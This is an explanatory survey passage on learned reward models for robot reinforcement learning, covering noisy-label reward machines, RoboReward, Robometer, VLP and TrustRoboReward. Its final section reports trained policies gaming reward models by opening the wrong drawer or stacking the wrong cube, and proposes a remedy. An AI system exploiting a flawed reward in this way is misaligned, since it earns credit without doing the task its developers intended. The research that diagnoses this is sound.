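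*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) used an AI labeller to detect the events. The labeller answers yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a drawer is open, and its answers move the machine between stages. Judging one image at a time is easier than judging a whole task, and the method succeeded more often than rewards based on a vision-language model's judgement of the full task. But a single wrong answer can leave the machine in the wrong stage for the rest of the attempt, whereas an error in one of thousands of comparisons usually changes the reward model only slightly.

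Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured this on a grid containing a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. The agent had to visit all six objects, red before blue and blue before green. At every step it received five yes-or-no labels, three for colour and two for shape, and the researchers flipped some of the correct labels at random:

| Labels flipped | Attempts with the wrong stage recorded | Success when trusting every label | Success with a belief over stages |
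|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

A simple estimate reproduces the second column fairly well. Flips probably matter most when the agent is standing on an object. Six objects with five labels each give 30 such labels. If e is the flip rate, the chance that at least one of them flips is 1 − (1 − e)³⁰, which gives 14%, 45% and 79%. By the same reasoning, longer tasks need more accurate labels. With 100 critical labels, a flip rate of 0.5% would spoil about 39% of attempts.

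### Keeping a belief over stages

The last column shows results for an agent that keeps a *belief*, a probability for every stage, instead of committing to a single stage. The agent updates its belief after each set of labels, taking into account how often the labeller makes each kind of error and which events can occur together.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues give an example in which the agent only has to reach a red object. The labeller detects 90% of true events and gives false alarms 5% of the time. It reports "red" but neither "circle" nor "triangle". Every object has a shape, and 58 of the 64 cells are empty, so a false alarm on an empty cell is much more likely than a missed shape. An agent that takes this into account still assigns a 94% probability to not having reached a red object, whereas an agent that trusts every label would conclude that it had finished. If the labeller reports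 both "red" and "circle", the first agent's probability of having finished rises to 84%.

The reward follows the belief. If reaching the object is worth 1, the doubtful report earns about 0.06 instead of the full reward.

Accounting for which events can occur together was essential. A simpler belief that ignored this never succeeded on the six-object task with 2% of labels flipped, while trusting every label succeeded 55% of the time. The method also needs a reasonable estimate of the labeller's error rates, which requires checking the labeller's answers against correct ones on a sample of recordings. Assuming half the true rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 52% to zero when 5% of labels were flipped.

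The approach also helped with real AI labels. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, Google's open model Gemma 4 judged correctly whether a drawer was open 75% of the time and whether a window was fully open only 59% of the time. It was at least 97% accurate about whether each was unlocked. The belief can use those reliable answers, because a locked drawer cannot be opened. These were the success rates:

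| Task | Trusting every label | Belief over stages | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

Some of the gain may come from the machines themselves, since the version that treated every label as correct used simpler ones without the unlocking stages. Experts wrote the machines used for training, although in separate tests a language model usually wrote equivalent ones. On the closing task, a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same AI labels, so the result depends on more than label accuracy.

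The belief update treats the errors at each step as independent. If a labeller mistakes a closed window for an open one in 20 consecutive images, the update counts this as 20 pieces of evidence, and the belief may become confidently wrong.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also tested AI estimates of how close the agent was to the next stage, adding them to the reward through a potential. The estimates sometimes sped up early learning, but on one grid task their errors lowered performance late in training. The best saved policy on that task still succeeded every time. So even when errors enter only through a potential, it is worth testing several saved policies against the success signal rather than automatically keeping the last one.

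## Reward models trained in advance on robot videos

The methods described so far collect labels separately for each task. Researchers can instead train a single reward model on videos of many robots and reuse it. The model takes a video and an instruction and returns a score, so new tasks need no new labels. But a mistake in its training labels can affect every task it is later used for.

According to *Robometer*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence took a related approach for its π*0.6 robot model, training a function that estimates how far the robot still is from its goal.

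### Where the labels come from

Most recorded robot attempts are successes, because people record them as demonstrations for other robots to copy. A reward model also needs failures, and some indication of how bad each one is. Developers get labels from four main sources:

| Source | What the label records | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | How far a person thinks the attempt got | People overlook brief events or use the scale differently |
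| Time order | Later frames of a successful attempt show more progress | The label keeps rising while the robot loses ground |
| Wrong instructions | A video fails at a task it was not recorded for | The video may partly fulfil the other instruction |
| AI scores | A score that a model wrote or edited | The model's misreadings become training targets |

Progress labels based on time order need no human annotation. In a successful video of T frames, Robometer's training data gives frame t a progress of t/T. Suppose a robot takes ten seconds to open a drawer, loses the handle after four and regains it after six. The label rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in those two seconds, although the robot has only returned to an earlier stage. If the recording continues after the drawer is open, the task is also wrongly labeled as unfinished until the last frame. To reduce this second error, the Robometer team watched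 ten recordings from each data source to find out when the task ended.

Wrong-instruction labels can understate the robot's progress. For example, a video of a robot opening a drawer gets zero progress under the instruction "grasp the handle", even though the robot grasped it. The labels can also be too easy to learn. If the two videos in a pair come from different rooms, the model can match each instruction to a room instead of to the robot's actions.

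### RoboReward: turning successes into failures

The *RoboReward* team, which published its models in January 2026, started with two collections. Open X-Embodiment contains about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot, and the team gave every demonstration it used the top score. RoboArena contains real successes and failures that people had scored for progress. The team converted everything to one scale:

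1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change.
3. There is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or several smaller ones.
4. The result misses one minor requirement.
5. The result meets every requirement.

The team turned demonstrations into failure examples by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" would count as partial progress and "clean the pot on the stove" as none. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the failures. A small language model then wrote an instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejected sets that did not fit the scale. The team also cut successful videos so that they ended before the robot had finished. GPT-5 mini checked these too, but it could miss an event when helping to write a label and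 miss it again when checking that label.

The team used 45,072 examples to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. It then compared 22 models on 2,831 new examples. One person had checked each test label, with GPT-5 mini's explanation of the score on the screen. The table gives the average distance between a model's score and the label for some of the models:

| Model | All examples | RoboArena only |
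|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy, since it helped to write and select the labels. RoboArena is the better test because its failures are real and people scored them. Fine-tuning improved the 8B model by only 0.08 there. The constructed failures did not help the 4B model on RoboArena, where its error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them. They reduced its error on the full benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85, but most of the failures outside RoboArena had been constructed in the same way. RoboArena uses only one type of robot, so the constructed failures may still help with real failures on other types. OpenAI and Google have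 since replaced the general models in this table.

In simulation, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The team then trained a physical arm on two tasks that were not in the training data. A policy that had learned from demonstrations practised for 6,000 steps and received a reward only at the end of each attempt. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

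| Source of the reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

On the drawer task, the ten-point gap between RoboReward and the person is a difference of two of the 20 trials. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, is much larger.

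Gemini's scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In one attempt the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini scored it 5 out of 5. In another the robot pulled the drawer open and scored only 2. When the team asked Gemini to describe the failed attempt, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. Its description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper about to grasp. Gemini identified the objects correctly both times but was wrong about what happened to them.

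### Robometer: learning from pairs of attempts

Many recordings of failures come without a progress score, but a program can still record that a successful attempt at the same task was better. *Robometer* (March 2026) therefore learns from comparisons as well as progress labels. Its training data contains over a million videos of 21 kinds of robot, and of people. The program builds the pairs automatically in three ways:

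- It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
- It pairs videos of different tasks and prefers the one that matches the instruction.
- It pairs a stretch of a successful video with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards.

Reversed videos train the model to recognize lost progress, which it cannot learn from the order of frames in successful attempts. They are an imperfect substitute for real setbacks, because a cup slipping and falling does not look like a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup. Robometer takes eight frames from each video as input, so it cannot use a recording's length to determine which attempt was better.

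The team tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. The recordings showed human hands and five kinds of robot, and three of these six were absent from the training data. The team measured how closely the predicted progress in successful videos followed time. They also computed Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

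| Training labels | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure hardly changed, and a model that only counted frames would get a perfect score on it. The second doubled, from a τ of 0.31 to 0.64. If there were no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66% to 82%. A reward model can therefore learn from time order what progress looks like and still be poor at telling a good attempt from a bad one.

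RoboReward 4B had a τ of 0.50 on the same recordings. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so more of Robometer's advantage came from its larger dataset than from its training method.

Robometer also worked better than RoboReward 4B as a reward on a physical robot. Practice with Robometer's scores raised the success rate from 20% to 85% on a simple task and from 20% to 70% on a task with two stages. With RoboReward 4B, the final rates were 55% and 20%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged RoboReward, because its developers had designed it to score finished attempts, and here it was also used to detect when an attempt was finished.

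### VLP: preferences from known skill levels

A program can also label pairs correctly if it knows in advance how skilful each robot was. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, used the scripted controllers for 45 Meta-World tasks to record attempts at three levels. The expert finishes the task, the medium robot stops halfway, and the third moves at random. On the drawer task, the medium robot grasps the handle but does not pull. Three rules then produce the labels:

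1. If both videos and the instruction belong to the same task, the more skilful robot wins.
2. If both videos show one task and the instruction describes another, they tie.
3. If the videos show different tasks, the one that matches the instruction wins, even if its robot moved at random.

The second and third rules can produce wrong labels. Under the instruction "open the window", a robot that expertly closes the window ranks equal to one that waves its arm, although closing the window moves away from the goal. Under "open the drawer", a robot moving randomly next to a drawer ranks above one expertly pressing a button. Neither opens the drawer, so the model may learn to reward the presence of a drawer instead of progress.

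On five tasks outside the training data, the model's labels agreed with a scripted teacher's on 97.4% of pairs. That is much more accurate than the general models in earlier sections, but the pairs were probably easier, since an expert is easy to tell from an arm moving at random. A half-trained policy, by contrast, produces many attempts that fall between the three levels.

Policies trained on 100 of these labels per task succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for policies trained on the scripted teacher's labels. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference reward describes some of the tasks badly. The two sets of labels differed on at most seven pairs per task, so chance may also have contributed to the gap.

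The first version of the paper described the preferences as made "without human annotations". People don't have to compare videos, but they do have to program a controller for every training task and decide what counts as halfway. The published version instead describes a one-time effort for each domain.

### TrustRoboReward: making scores agree with comparisons

When a model both scores attempts and compares them, its answers can conflict. *TrustRoboReward* (August 2026) used GPT-5 mini to label RoboReward's videos in both ways. On about 20% of pairs, the attempt with the lower score won the direct comparison. Because the comparisons matched human judgement better, the paper edited the scores to fit them.

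The method makes the smallest changes to the scores, measured by the sum of squared changes, that remove every contradiction with the comparisons. Suppose attempts A, B and C have scores of 1, 4 and 2, but the comparisons rank A worst and C best. B and C are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both scores with their average, 3. B and C now tie, which no longer contradicts the comparisons but does not reflect the preference for C. The method then rounds any fractional scores to whole numbers.

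If the comparisons give the true order, the edited scores, before rounding, are at least as close to the true scores as the original ones. If a comparison is wrong, the same edit can damage good scores. For example, suppose GPT-5 mini correctly gives 4 to a robot that opens the right drawer most of the way and 2 to one that opens the wrong drawer, but then ranks the second higher in a direct comparison. The edit gives both attempts a 3. If GPT-5 mini makes the same mistake in its scores and its comparisons, they don't conflict, so the method changes nothing.

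Most of the improvement in accuracy came from adding comparisons to the training data. RoboReward 4B picked the right attempt in 58% of test pairs. A model of the same size reached 82% after training on unedited scores and comparisons, and 83% with edited scores and an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Those last two changes had a larger effect on how often the model's scores agreed with its own comparisons, which rose from 65% to 72%. On the original 1-to-5 scoring task, RoboReward 8B was more accurate than both TrustRoboReward models.

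The team used these rewards to train a model that generates robot videos. Human judges preferred the results to those obtained with RoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons. The team has not tested the rewards on a physical robot.

### Why false positives do more harm

A false positive is a high score for a failed attempt, and a false negative is a low score for a successful one. RoboReward's benchmark penalizes them equally: scoring a true 1 as a 5 counts as a four-point error, and so does scoring a true 5 as a 1. But the two errors have different effects on a robot trained to raise its score.

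Failures far outnumber successes early in training. In the toy monkey task, the robot initially succeeded 5% of the time, so 100 attempts would contain about five successes and 95 failures. A reward model that missed a fifth of the successes and gave full reward to a tenth of the failures would reward four successes and nine or ten failures, so about 70% of all rewards would go to failed attempts.

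Training also makes rewarded behaviour more common, so one false positive can lead to many more. A false negative usually does less harm, because the robot can still learn from the successes that the model recognises. But if the model misses nearly every success, the robot has almost nothing to learn from.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) supports this asymmetry with experiments that randomly flipped a simulated robot's rewards. Performance fell sharply as false positives became more common, while false negatives did much less damage. Because the flips were random, the results suggest that false positives can slow learning even when they don't consistently reward the same failure.

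Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same pattern in games where agents follow written instructions. In their tests, agents rewarded for text-image or text-video similarity often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The similarity models gave high scores even when the video was played backwards or the instruction had "do not" in front of it.

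Their theoretical argument treats the reward model's score as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn. If the estimate is never too high, there is a limit on how much performance the agent can lose by relying on it. False negatives leave this limit unchanged, but a single overestimate can raise it, which allows a larger loss without guaranteeing one.

Requiring a higher probability before counting an attempt as a success reduces false positives. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether a robot had succeeded, but the model judged too many failed attempts to be successes. The researchers then counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of false positives on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand. The threshold does not help when the model is confident that a failed attempt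 succeeded.

### Robots that exploit these models

Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures rose with Robometer. Its developers recommend ending an attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, 73% of the real successes passed this threshold, compared with 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Raising the threshold might therefore exclude more successes than wrong-drawer failures.

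RoboReward 8B had the same problem. The table shows how much each outcome changed during training in simulation, in percentage points:

| Source of the reward | Success | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

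The behaviour carried over to a physical arm. Before training on any of these rewards, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of 120 trials. After training in simulation on Robometer's scores, it opened the wrong drawer in 24%, compared with 10% after training on the simulator's own record.

Robometer was trained on wrong-instruction labels meant to prevent this. Those labels pair videos of different tasks from a very large collection, where the scene alone may often show which video matches the instruction. Telling apart two drawers in the same cabinet requires a finer distinction, and its training data may have included few such examples.

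Whether a robot learns such a mistake also depends on what else it tends to do. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with another cube nearby. Luo and colleagues applied their check of the initial policy to three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that Robometer would reinforce the mistake in only one. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and removed the mistake in the other two.

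In the remedy shown in the last row of the table, the simulator redraws each attempt with every object the instruction does not mention back in its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images. A robot that opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one then appears to have opened nothing. The method needs no labels, but it needs a way to redraw the scene, which is much harder with video from a real camera. It also cannot correct errors about the object the instruction mentions, such as a full score when the gripper is beside a drawer that is still shut.
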